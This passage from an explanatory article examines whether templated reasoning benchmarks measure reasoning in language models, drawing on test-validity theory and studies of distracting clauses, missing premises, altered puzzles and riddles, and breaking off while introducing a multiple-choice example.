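# When templated reasoning tasks fail to measure reasoning in language models

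## What a templated reasoning task is and what its score is taken to show

Templated reasoning tasks are test problems that follow a small number of fixed patterns. Researchers use them to find out how well language models reason. A pattern can be as strict as a sum with blanks for the numbers, or as loose as a type of question that always calls for the same type of reply. Problems that share a pattern can be solved the same way, so a model that has learned the method will score well. Whether the score also shows an ability to reason is the kind of measurement problem that psychologists and educational testers have argued over for about a century, and much of the vocabulary researchers now apply to AI tests comes from them.

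### Benchmarks, items, constructs and scores

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a dataset and a metric, a rule for reducing a system's results to one number, that a research community adopts to represent some task or ability. Benchmarking began outside AI. In the 1960s, computer buyers ran the same program on several machines to choose between them. From the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored common tests for speech recognition and machine translation.

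Those early tests had narrow, practical targets. Later benchmarks were meant to measure general abilities such as "language understanding", and Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can represent such an ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum of everything in the world, where a door marked "Everything Else" opens onto the street.

An item is a single question or exercise in a test. A construct is the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure", according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Here the construct is reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what follows from what one has been told. Nobody can observe it directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a guide to validity in AI evaluation, contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which can be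 counted, with "mathematical reasoning", which needs a working definition and then several indirect indicators. The score summarizes what the test taker did. For most benchmarks, it is the percentage of items answered correctly.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. This score supports the prediction that the model will get about 86% of further questions made the same way right, with a margin of error, by ordinary sampling theory, of roughly three percentage points either way. More questions would shrink the margin. But people usually go further and read the score as "strong reasoning ability", which extends the result to differently worded questions, other formats and the work the model will do after release. No number of extra questions made the same way would support that extension.

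The gap between what a test measures and what its score is taken to show is common. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists it among the field's open problems. The post gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that is based on measured accuracy on math problems.

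### Two kinds of template

A generator template is a problem text with slots for names, numbers or facts, which a person or program can fill to produce many items. *The interactive reading task*, a paper on automatic test writing, gives X + Y = ? as about the smallest possible example. Each letter stands for a whole number from 0 to 9, so the template yields a hundred items. A richer template in the same paper is about the number of pieces that result from cutting whole fruits into equal parts, with slots for the kind of fruit, the number of fruits and the size of the parts.

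Test psychologists sort the slots by whether changing them affects difficulty. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) uses "radical" for a feature that changes how hard an item is and "incidental" for a surface feature that does not. Swapping apples for pears changes an incidental, while swapping thirds for sevenths may well change a radical, at least for a child. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of task generators for training and testing language models, makes the same division between difficulty parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, and stylistic parameters, such as variable names and the framing of the problem.

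An argument template is a stock line of reasoning that gives the expected answer to a whole class of items. One such item is "Every baker in a town owns a bicycle, and Marta owns a bicycle. Must Marta be a baker?" The answer is no, because the rule applies in only one direction, and people who are not bakers may own bicycles too. If the item is about nurses and umbrellas instead, the same reasoning works with only those two words changed.

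A generator template fixes the form of the question, an argument template fixes the form of the answer, and either can occur without the other. A program can print any number of Sudoku grids from one generator template, and each grid will have its own solution, though the same method solves them all. A hundred teachers who share no wording can write a hundred questions that the reply about Marta would answer. Both sets of items are templated tasks, because a test taker who knows the pattern knows how to reach the answer before reading the details.

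### The correlation item

One item of this sort will serve as the running example:

> Across 200 towns, those with more garden centres per resident also have longer average lifespans. A councillor wants to subsidise garden centres so that residents will live longer. Do the figures show that garden centres lengthen lives?

The expected answer is no, because correlation is not causation. A third factor, such as household income, could account for both, since richer people buy more plants and also tend to live longer.

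Without the garden centres, this form remains: A and B rise together, but that doesn't show that A causes B, since C may cause both to rise. The same form fits many other items once the test taker supplies a C.

| A | B | C, the third factor |
|---|---|---|
| Garden centres per resident | Average lifespan | Household income |
| A child's shoe size | The child's reading score | Age |
| Umbrella sales on a given day | Road accidents on that day | Rain |
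| Fire engines sent to a fire | Cost of the damage | Size of the fire |
| Number of churches in a city | Number of burglaries | Population |

A generator with twenty entries for A and twenty for B would produce 400 such items. Every answer would have the same verdict and the same middle sentence, and a short list of candidates for C (wealth, age, population, weather) would be enough to complete nearly all of them.

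A statistics teacher would accept the answer. A pupil who reached it unaided, without having met the slogan, would have done some real thinking. But a test taker who knows the slogan can write most of the answer before reading the question, and the two written answers would look much the same.

### Why test makers use templates

Templates help test makers produce enough items with less work. Sommer and Arendasy describe the ordinary way of writing a test for people: experts define the trait, write items one at a time, send them to an independent panel, revise them, send them back, and finally try them on a sample of test takers. Writers need repeated training to do this well. Demand for items has also grown, because many tests now run on request throughout the year and people who take one early can memorise questions and pass them on. The Educational Testing Service, a large American testing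 organisation, has used templates in admissions tests, and other test makers have used them for Canada's medical licensing exam.

Fresh items matter even more when testing language models, because their training data may contain any test that someone has put online. A generator can quickly replace the whole test. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark made of algorithmic puzzles, can produce more than 10^20 different Sudoku items by varying the number of empty cells, permuting the digits and shuffling positions. No model will have been trained on more than a tiny fraction of them. The paper claims only that this protects against the memorisation of exact instances.

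Templates also let designers control difficulty. In *Reasoning Core* (2026), a suite of generators for logic, planning and mathematics, each task has a "difficulty knob", a single number that adjusts properties such as the depth of a proof, the number of variables or the length of a plan. Human experts find this kind of control hard. Sommer and Arendasy report that correlations between the difficulty experts predicted and the difficulty test takers experienced ranged from below 0.10 to 0.80. Generators built on a tested theory of how people solve the items did better, with correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.90.

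Those correlations come from human test takers, and a designer cannot assume that whatever makes an item hard for people also makes it hard for a model. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, has fifteen settings that differ in features such as the number of distractors and the number of attacking and defending arguments. The paper explicitly presents these settings as steps in structural richness, without claiming that they are calibrated steps in difficulty.

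Templates also allow exact scoring. A program that fills the slots can usually compute the answer from the same values, so nobody has to judge the response. This removes disagreement between markers, and scoring takes very little computation, even for a million responses. *REASONING GYM* requires every task to permit automatic checking. *ArgGYM* runs each candidate problem through a symbolic engine, a program that applies formal rules of argument, and discards any that fail its checks.

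Answer keys can be generated automatically, however, only when the answer is a computable function of the inputs, a limit described in *VeRA* (2026), a system that turns existing benchmark problems into generators. Competition mathematics with numerical answers qualifies, as do constraint puzzles and planning. Conceptual multiple-choice questions, commonsense questions and proofs need answer keys from another source.

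The correlation item is on the other side of that boundary. A program can insert "garden centres" and "lifespans", but it cannot calculate from those words whether one causes the other or what a good justification would contain. The easiest solution is to write one answer key for the template and use it for every item, but a test maker who does this turns a generator template into an argument template, perhaps without noticing.

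Sommer and Arendasy's review identifies two further drawbacks of templates. If one template leaks, every item made from it is compromised. The number of templates also limits how many items can differ in their measurement properties rather than only in their wording. The applications they reviewed used between 6 and about 60 templates. A benchmark with a million items may therefore contain only a few dozen distinct tests.

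### Validity belongs to the interpretation

People often speak of a valid test as they would of an accurate clock. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, rejected that way of speaking. For Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, published in 1995, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the meaning that people give to a score and the actions they take on the strength of it. It is not a property of the test. The professional standards for American testing adopted much the same position, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes their 2014 edition to the effect that the object of evaluation is the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, "not the test itself". (Rival theories, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) groups under the name of correspondence accounts, do place validity in the instrument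 or its outcomes.)

A court case that Shepard recalls shows why the distinction matters in practice. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to job performance. Whether the tests measured intelligence did not settle the case, because the same score could support a statement about intelligence without supporting a decision about promotion.

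The score on the 400 correlation items can also be interpreted narrowly or broadly. A high score is decent evidence that a model can apply the rule about correlation to pairs of trends. The claim that the model reasons well about causes is much broader and needs evidence beyond the score. Without that evidence, whether it does remains an open question.

Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's example is a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems and no logical, causal, analogical or spatial reasoning. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences that come from something other than the construct. Messick holds that both occur in every assessment, so the useful question is how much of each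 a test contains.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers them, as when weak readers fail a chemistry test because its prose is too dense. The same thing happens to language models when a benchmark requires a rigid output format and a correct solution loses marks for a misplaced bracket. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, through clues in the item or familiarity with the material. Messick's examples are a comprehension passage that some readers already know well and a musical sight-reading exercise that uses a piece the performer has practiced. A familiar stock reply to correlation items is another source of construct-irrelevant easiness.

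Stanford AIMS Lab puts the point in an equation. The response of model *i* to item *j* is

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

where θ is the model's standing on the construct, N is its standing on some irrelevant factor, and λ and γ give the weight of each in that item. The last term, z, holds whatever is peculiar to the item. Averaging over many items makes the z terms cancel out. It does nothing to N, which enters one item after another with the same sign. Let N be familiarity with the stock reply, and 400 items from one template will produce a very steady score in which θ and N are mixed in unknown proportions. If the tester can observe N, there is a remedy. A model's preference for option A, for instance, disappears from the average once the tester randomises the order of the options. Familiarity with a line of argument is harder to observe, and a single benchmark cannot separate it from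 ability.

It is not always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious" and gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. The correlation item raises the same difficulty. To name household income as the third factor, a test-taker has to know that richer people tend to live longer. A tester might treat that knowledge as part of causal reasoning or as irrelevant general knowledge, and the meaning of the score depends on that choice.

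Messick organises the evidence under six aspects of validity, which he does not intend as separate kinds of validity. He allows that a tester may lack one form of evidence if the rest of the argument is strong enough without it.

| Aspect | What it concerns | What a reasoning benchmark would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items are relevant to the construct and represent its important parts | A stated boundary for "reasoning", and items from all over the territory inside it |
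| Substantive | Whether test takers really use the mental processes that the theory describes | Evidence that models work the problem through, since a correct answer could also come from recall |
| Structural | Whether the scoring reflects how the parts of the construct fit together | A reason for averaging logic, arithmetic and causal items into one percentage, or else separate scores |
| Generalizability | Whether the score keeps its meaning across tasks, settings, groups and occasions | Similar results with other item types, other wordings and repeated runs |
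| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Close agreement with different reasoning tests, and weaker agreement with tests of memory |
| Consequential | What follows, intended or not, from using the scores | A look at how developers and buyers use the ranking, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in the test |

Templated tasks can do fairly well on some of these criteria. A generator makes it easy to repeat a test with fresh items, which bears on part of the generalizability row. Templated tasks are weakest on the substantive row, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model worked out its answer or already had it.

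### What benchmark authors offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often people who build benchmarks supply evidence of this kind. The review searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for language model benchmarks, and narrowed them to 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering the ability it targeted, the task and metric used to measure that ability, and the claims it based on the results.

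| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks aimed at reasoning | 18.5% |
| Articles that defined the ability they measured | 78.2% |
| Definitions, among those given, that were contested | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that used exact matching at least in part | 81.3% |
| Benchmarks that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Articles that offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

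The 81.3% figure for exact matching shows how strongly the field leans towards questions with a single short answer, but it isn't a problem in itself. Exact matching marks a response correct only if it agrees with the answer key, which is the right way to score a sum and a poor way to score a justification. The 16.0% figure is harder to defend, because without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead on a leaderboard reflects a difference between models or the chance selection of test items.

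For reasoning, the contested definitions probably matter most, because a test maker who has not settled what reasoning covers cannot say what the items leave out. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and two of their co-authors on the review, links the problem to a change in what AI researchers try to measure. Within a decade, the field moved from well-defined targets, such as recognising handwritten digits, to vague ones, such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness", and its methods have not yet caught up. The paper compares the result to LinkedIn telling people who finish a puzzle quickly that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs.

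The choice of items also drew criticism. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew their items only from readily available data. Reusing existing questions can limit what a benchmark measures. For example, people writing an exam to be taken without calculators will have chosen numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses their questions has the same easy numbers, so its score is a poor guide to performance on larger ones.

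The review has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside the six conferences. The percentages describe benchmarks of every kind, so they may not hold for reasoning benchmarks alone. Many of the answers also depend on judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

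In the appendix, the reviewers recorded whether each article's claims stayed within its authors' own definition of the ability. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, which complicates the usual complaint that benchmark authors oversell. Overclaiming seems to come instead from definitions loose enough to admit almost any claim, or from later users. Raji and colleagues found that later users had overclaimed with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Other researchers came to treat both as measures of general progress, which went beyond what their creators had planned.

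Similarly, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of word problems, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

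## What a fixed argument pattern leaves untested

Whoever writes a GSM8K problem picks a question that has an answer, supplies every number needed to reach it and usually leaves out irrelevant numbers. The solver does none of this work, so the score shows little about how it would handle a problem that hasn't been prepared this way. This is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test covers only part of the ability it is meant to measure.

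### Six parts of solving a problem

Suppose the councillor takes the garden-centre proposal and a folder of statistics to an analyst at the town hall. The analyst's work has roughly six parts, and in the templated version of the question, the item writer has already done half of them.

| Part | The analyst's job | The same part in the templated item |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Work out that the council needs to know what a subsidy would do to lifespans | The writer has done it |
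| Choosing the relevant facts | Find the useful figures in the folder and spot what is missing | The writer has done it |
| Deciding which pattern applies | Find out why some towns have more garden centres than others | The writer has done it, since every item needs the same pattern |
| Carrying the pattern out | Name a third factor and explain how it could raise both figures | The solver does it |
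| Checking | See whether the towns with more garden centres really are richer | It earns nothing, since any plausible factor satisfies the answer key |
| Revising | Change the explanation if they aren't | It never comes up |

A solver may be good at carrying out an argument pattern but poor at deciding when it applies, and a test that only requires carrying out the pattern would not reveal this weakness.

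*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) divides the middle of this list into four stages, drawing on psychologists' accounts of how people solve word problems. In its example, taken from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the solver has to find her daily income. The solver first removes the story details, leaving an amount produced, two amounts used and a price. The solver then plans the calculation, (x − y − z) × u, puts in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and works out the answer, 18. Choosing the pattern is part of planning. Framing and checking have no stage of their own, and problems like Janet's require little of either.

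### The same question after a lottery

The correlation item has a twin that looks much like it and needs the opposite answer:

> A council drew lots among 20,000 residents over 60. The 10,000 winners received free membership of a garden centre, and the others received nothing. Ten years later, 1,500 of the winners and 1,800 of the others had died. Do the figures show that free membership helped residents live longer?

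Here the answer is yes, membership did reduce deaths. A third factor such as household income, the stock explanation, can't account for the difference because a random draw chose the winners. The two groups were therefore nearly alike in income and every other trait they had at the start, including traits nobody thought to record. A gap of 300 deaths between groups of this size is also far too large to be due to chance. The figures don't show how membership helped, or whether a subsidy for garden centres would do the same for a whole town.

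A solver's expected score on a mixed set of items is roughly *s* × *e*, where *s* is the probability that it chooses the right argument pattern and *e* is the probability that it carries out that pattern correctly once chosen. If a test has 400 items from the same argument template, a solver that always applies "correlation is not causation" has an *s* of 1 without having chosen anything, so the score measures only *e*. Adding more items from that template doesn't change this. A tester can also test the choice of pattern by pairing each item with a twin that looks similar but needs a different pattern, and giving credit only when both answers are right. The solver with one stock reply can still get half the individual items right, but it gets none of the pairs.

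After enough pairs, a solver could still learn to say yes whenever a question mentions drawing lots. A third version would expose a solver that relies on this rule. In it, the council draws lots to pick 20,000 residents for a survey, and those who belong to a garden centre turn out to live longer. The draw determines who is surveyed but not who joins a garden centre, so the stock reply is right again. A generator could produce thousands of these triples, but the set would then be a templated task with three branches. Each added version makes a shortcut harder to find but doesn't rule one out.

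### Irrelevant clauses

Researchers have tested language models in several ways on problems that show a familiar pattern but where following it gives the wrong answer. The best-known example comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned GSM8K problems into generator templates. It also introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of problems named for an added sentence that seems relevant but requires no operation and doesn't change the answer.

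In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers), subtracted the five and answered 185. So did Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B. All the models tested lost accuracy on problems with irrelevant details like this, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini dropped by over 65%. The researchers then showed models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant detail. Several models recovered little or no accuracy, though some weaker ones improved a great deal.

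*GSM-Symbolic* offers a plausible cause, that the models had trained on problems containing only necessary information. On such problems, turning every number into an operation usually works. The paper's broader conclusion, that models match patterns instead of reasoning, is more disputed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, challenged the statistics behind its results on changed names and numbers, but did not address its results on irrelevant clauses.

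Qu and Gomes give a more exact account of the failure. They made their own NoOp problems because the originals were never public. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distracting clauses for each template, and a person picked one that was plausible enough to mislead. They also wrote control versions to find out which feature of an extra clause caused the errors. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, when it wrote out its working.

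| Version of the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added clause | 95.0% |
| Harmless description, no number | 94.1% |
| Clause that requires one more step | 91.2% |
| Harmless description containing a number | 89.8% |
| Distracting clause containing the same number | 78.0% |

Adding a clause that made the problem longer to solve barely lowered accuracy, but adding an irrelevant clause lowered it far more. This is hard to explain if the model's weakness is in calculation. Accuracy fell further for Google's Gemma-2-9B, from 85.9% to 55.6%.

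To find the stage that caused the errors, Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama solved with the harmless clause but failed with the distracting one. They ran both versions and copied the model's internal values from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22 of 80, copying fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36 it made almost no difference, so the wrong plan must have formed in between. Between those layers, they identified 134 attention heads (components that move information between words) that counteracted the distraction. When they doubled the output of those heads, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of a similar number of heads elsewhere.

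They also switched off the planning heads on problems that Llama normally solved. In one problem, fog spreads over a city 42 miles wide. Each 3-mile stretch takes 398 minutes, so the whole city takes 14 times as long, or 5,572 minutes. With the planning heads off, the model calculated the time per mile correctly but then answered that the whole city would take 398 minutes. With the same number of other heads off instead, it followed the right plan but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off attributed 91% of the failures in the first condition to planning, compared with 10% in the second.

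So a model can have an orderly method for word problems and still be easy to mislead at one stage. That fits the facts better than the claim that models don't reason at all. But every model in the study dates from 2024, so the results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still make errors like subtracting the small kiwis from the total when size doesn't affect the count.

### Missing premises

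Another approach is to remove a necessary fact. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the resulting problems formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from the premises P. A well-posed problem has exactly one such answer. If the set no longer has exactly one member after a premise is removed, the problem lacks a premise it needs, and the right response is to say so.

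Fan and colleagues built four sets of problems that can't be answered as written. Some were formulas to evaluate with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Others joined the story from one word problem to the question from another, so that a passage about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils she had. The most useful set was 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed from each, because results can be compared with those on the intact originals. On the damaged versions, OpenAI's o1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer in 55.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 46.9% and DeepSeek R1 in only 16.5%. All three almost never declined an intact problem. R1 also wrote about two and a half times as much on the damaged problems as on the intact ones. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

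Models had much less trouble with the cookies and pencils, and even R1 declined 84.3% of those problems. They did worst where the problem still looked like an ordinary exercise. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a study of how models gather information in conversation, explains that a missing premise is also hard to spot because nothing in an incomplete question shows what it lacks, whereas an ambiguous question contains its competing readings. The solver can assume a value without saying so, and nobody will notice until the answer comes out wrong.

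When a model checks whether a question can be answered, it may notice that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model's working mentioned the missing information and whether its final answer took account of it. The tested models did well on solvable questions but declined only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete ones. The lowest figure came from a small open model, so it doesn't indicate how the best systems of 2026 would perform. Training on incomplete questions raised the share declined by an open model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, the model's working identified the gap in 77.8% of incomplete questions, so in roughly one in seven it wrote that something was missing and answered anyway.

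Gu and colleagues then trained models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. After this training, the models declined to answer nearly every time they identified a gap. This suggests that much of the failure was a habit. Training on mathematics and programming mostly rewards correct answers to solvable problems, and on such problems, checking whether an answer exists earns no extra reward.

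In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to tell complete questions from incomplete ones. Given one question of each kind, a classifier trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another would identify the incomplete one 77% to 97% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore differed between the two kinds of question, even though the models routinely answered the incomplete ones. But using the classifier to decide when a model should hold back did not reliably improve results in conversation, mostly because the models made poor use of the clarification they received.

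*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) includes a problem with a price missing. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that nobody could work out the total in dollars. When the question instead began by supposing that Jones sold each item for $3, a figure found nowhere in the problem, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. The second reply is defensible, since "given that" can introduce a supposition, and $42 follows from this one. In questions about a reading passage, models sometimes claimed that the passage itself contained the invented figure, which is harder to defend.

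A benchmark at any level of difficulty can test whether a model notices that a problem is flawed. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, includes some that its editors had rejected because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. For these, a solver has to explain that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. A confident solution counts as wrong, and so does a refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics.

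### Altered puzzles

Famous puzzles test the choice of pattern especially well because their answers are widely known. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects 164 altered problems, with 84 from mathematics competitions and a standard mathematics benchmark, and 80 based on ten well-known puzzles. For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five new conditions for each of 220 originals. Automatic checks and a human reviewer then kept only those that were consistent, solvable and led to a different answer.

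One puzzle alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never changes. A reasoning model treated this as too trivial to be the real question, read "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle came with a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, an exercise in moving discs between pegs, but the model treated the word "not" as a typo.

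With extended reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original competition problems and 29.6% of the altered ones. With it off, the model solved 43.4% of the altered ones. When Jang and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), accuracy rose to 51.5% on the altered problems but fell to 28.7% on the originals. The long reasoning helped the model solve hard problems, but it also gave the model room to revert to the familiar version of an altered problem. This was common among the models tested, but not universal. On the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% with reasoning off and 52.8% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way.

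Real users make typing errors, and a helpful assistant often has to guess what they meant. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting an error isn't unreasonable in itself, so they tried adding hints to follow the problem as written, with an assurance that it contained no typing errors. With these hints, Qwen3-32B scored between 36.0% and 42.7% on the altered competition problems, depending on the wording. Treating the changes as typing errors seems to explain some of the failure, but not most of it.

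*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests models from 2026 on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions, in which a few changed words remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday is three days after Friday. Nine models answered every item ten times, and a hundred adults each answered three original and three altered riddles. The figures below for individual models are statistical estimates that account for differences between riddles.

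| Solver | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The model that scored highest on the genuine riddles scored lowest on the altered ones. Nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on the genuine riddles, so a test using only those would have missed the largest difference between them.

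The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The participants had as long as they liked, while none of the models used its extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the study measures the models' quick replies. It is hard to predict from older results whether longer reasoning would have helped, since it hurt several of the models that Jang and colleagues tested. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), however, the models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst on disguised probability puzzles. One of that study's puzzles altered the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle in which the contestant does better by switching doors, so that staying was the right choice. Several models still recommended switching.

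The wording of the riddles also encourages a clever answer. "How is this possible?" is an odd question about a cowboy who leaves on Monday, and a cooperative listener might well suspect a catch. Yet four in five of the human answers and nine in ten of Gemini's were right, so the plain reading was still available.

### Twenty instances of one inference

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) gives some idea of what extra instances of one template add to a test. Default reasoning means drawing a sensible conclusion from a rule that has exceptions. For example, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety probably flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, most from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Each pattern had 20 ordinary instances, such as ones about dogs with tails, and 20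 matching instances with invented words, such as "zarpies" that live in the ocean.

For the 15 least controversial patterns, the rates at which models answered yes to the ordinary instances and to the nonsense ones had an average correlation of 0.95. Models have no facts to draw on about made-up things like zarpies, so this is decent evidence that their answers didn't depend on knowledge of dogs and birds. It also suggests that using several instances of each pattern made the measurements more precise but added little else.

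The correlation compares how often the models say yes, regardless of which answers were right, so it is not evidence that they reasoned well. A model that says yes to everything, or no to everything, has identical rates on dogs and zarpies. The figure is also somewhat unreliable. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken checked it by drawing random samples of instances, the average correlation was 0.716 with 5 per pattern and 0.723 with 20. So small a difference does not support their inference that all 20 were necessary, and it does not explain the gap between 0.72 and 0.95.

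The more revealing part of the study kept the premises and changed the question. From "dogs have tails" and "David is a dog", one can reasonably infer that David has a tail, but this doesn't follow deductively, since some dogs have none. On this pattern, models were right 80.5% of the time when asked about reasonable inference and 25.1% of the time when asked about deduction. Models that did better on the first question tended to do worse on the second. Some may have said yes by default, which would score well on the first and badly on the second. As with the garden centres, detecting this would require a matching question with the opposite answer.

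### Is applying a schema reasoning?

A defender of templated tests can accept all of these results and still dispute the conclusions critics draw from them. People also reason with schemas, which are learned general patterns that they can fill with new details. A doctor who recognises appendicitis doesn't work it out from cell biology, but we still consider that thinking. Logic is largely a collection of argument templates. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning roughly as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another. By that definition, applying a learned schema correctly is reasoning, wherever the schema came from.

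Some evidence supports this defence. Qu and Gomes found that simple classifiers could recover words such as "Janet" and "ducks" from Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity in the early layers, but did no better than chance from layer 22 onwards. Information about which arithmetic operations the problem needed remained easy to recover. This suggests that when the model produces an answer, it seems to be working with something more abstract than the story's wording.

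Carrying out a schema can also be difficult. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave early reasoning models the complete solution procedure for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it. They failed at about the same number of discs as they did without the procedure. The models are old now, but the experiment shows that following a procedure is a distinct ability and that templated tasks can measure it.

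Executing a schema and selecting it are different abilities. Models struggled with selection in the altered riddles, although most had no trouble adding three days to Friday. People also have to develop this ability. Fascendini and colleagues describe research in which children between three and seven gradually learned to tell questions that need an inventive answer from questions that only sound as if they do. They also consider the argument that looking for a trick is a rational bet, since nearly everything that sounds like a riddle has one. They answer that betting on a question's form, even rationally, is not the same as assessing its content. That seems right, though most people rely on form most of the time and do well by it.

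The distinction between applying a schema and selecting one is less clear than critics sometimes suggest. A student who sees that a lottery rules out household income as an explanation probably learned this in the same statistics course as the slogan that correlation isn't causation. Selecting a schema may mean applying further schemas about when the first ones hold. People also select badly, in their own way. In the riddle study, they missed half of the genuine riddles, often because they took the words too literally. If overusing a favourite pattern showed that a solver couldn't reason, it would count against the human participants too.

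A solver that correctly applies the rule about correlation to 400 pairs of trends has reasoned 400 times, but in the same way each time and about cases that someone else had already sorted. The score can't show what the solver would do with an unsorted case. This limitation of the test is not evidence that a model reasons poorly. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, for which no test writer could have chosen the method in advance.

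## How answers can be guessed from surface cues

Sometimes a solver can get an item right without applying any argument pattern, because the wording gives the answer away. Suppose a test maker turns the garden-centre item into a multiple-choice question with these options:

> A. Yes, because the groups compared were alike in other ways.
>
> B. Yes, because gardening is healthy.
>
> C. No, because plants have no effect on health.
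>
> D. No, because a third factor, such as household income, may account for the difference in lifespans.

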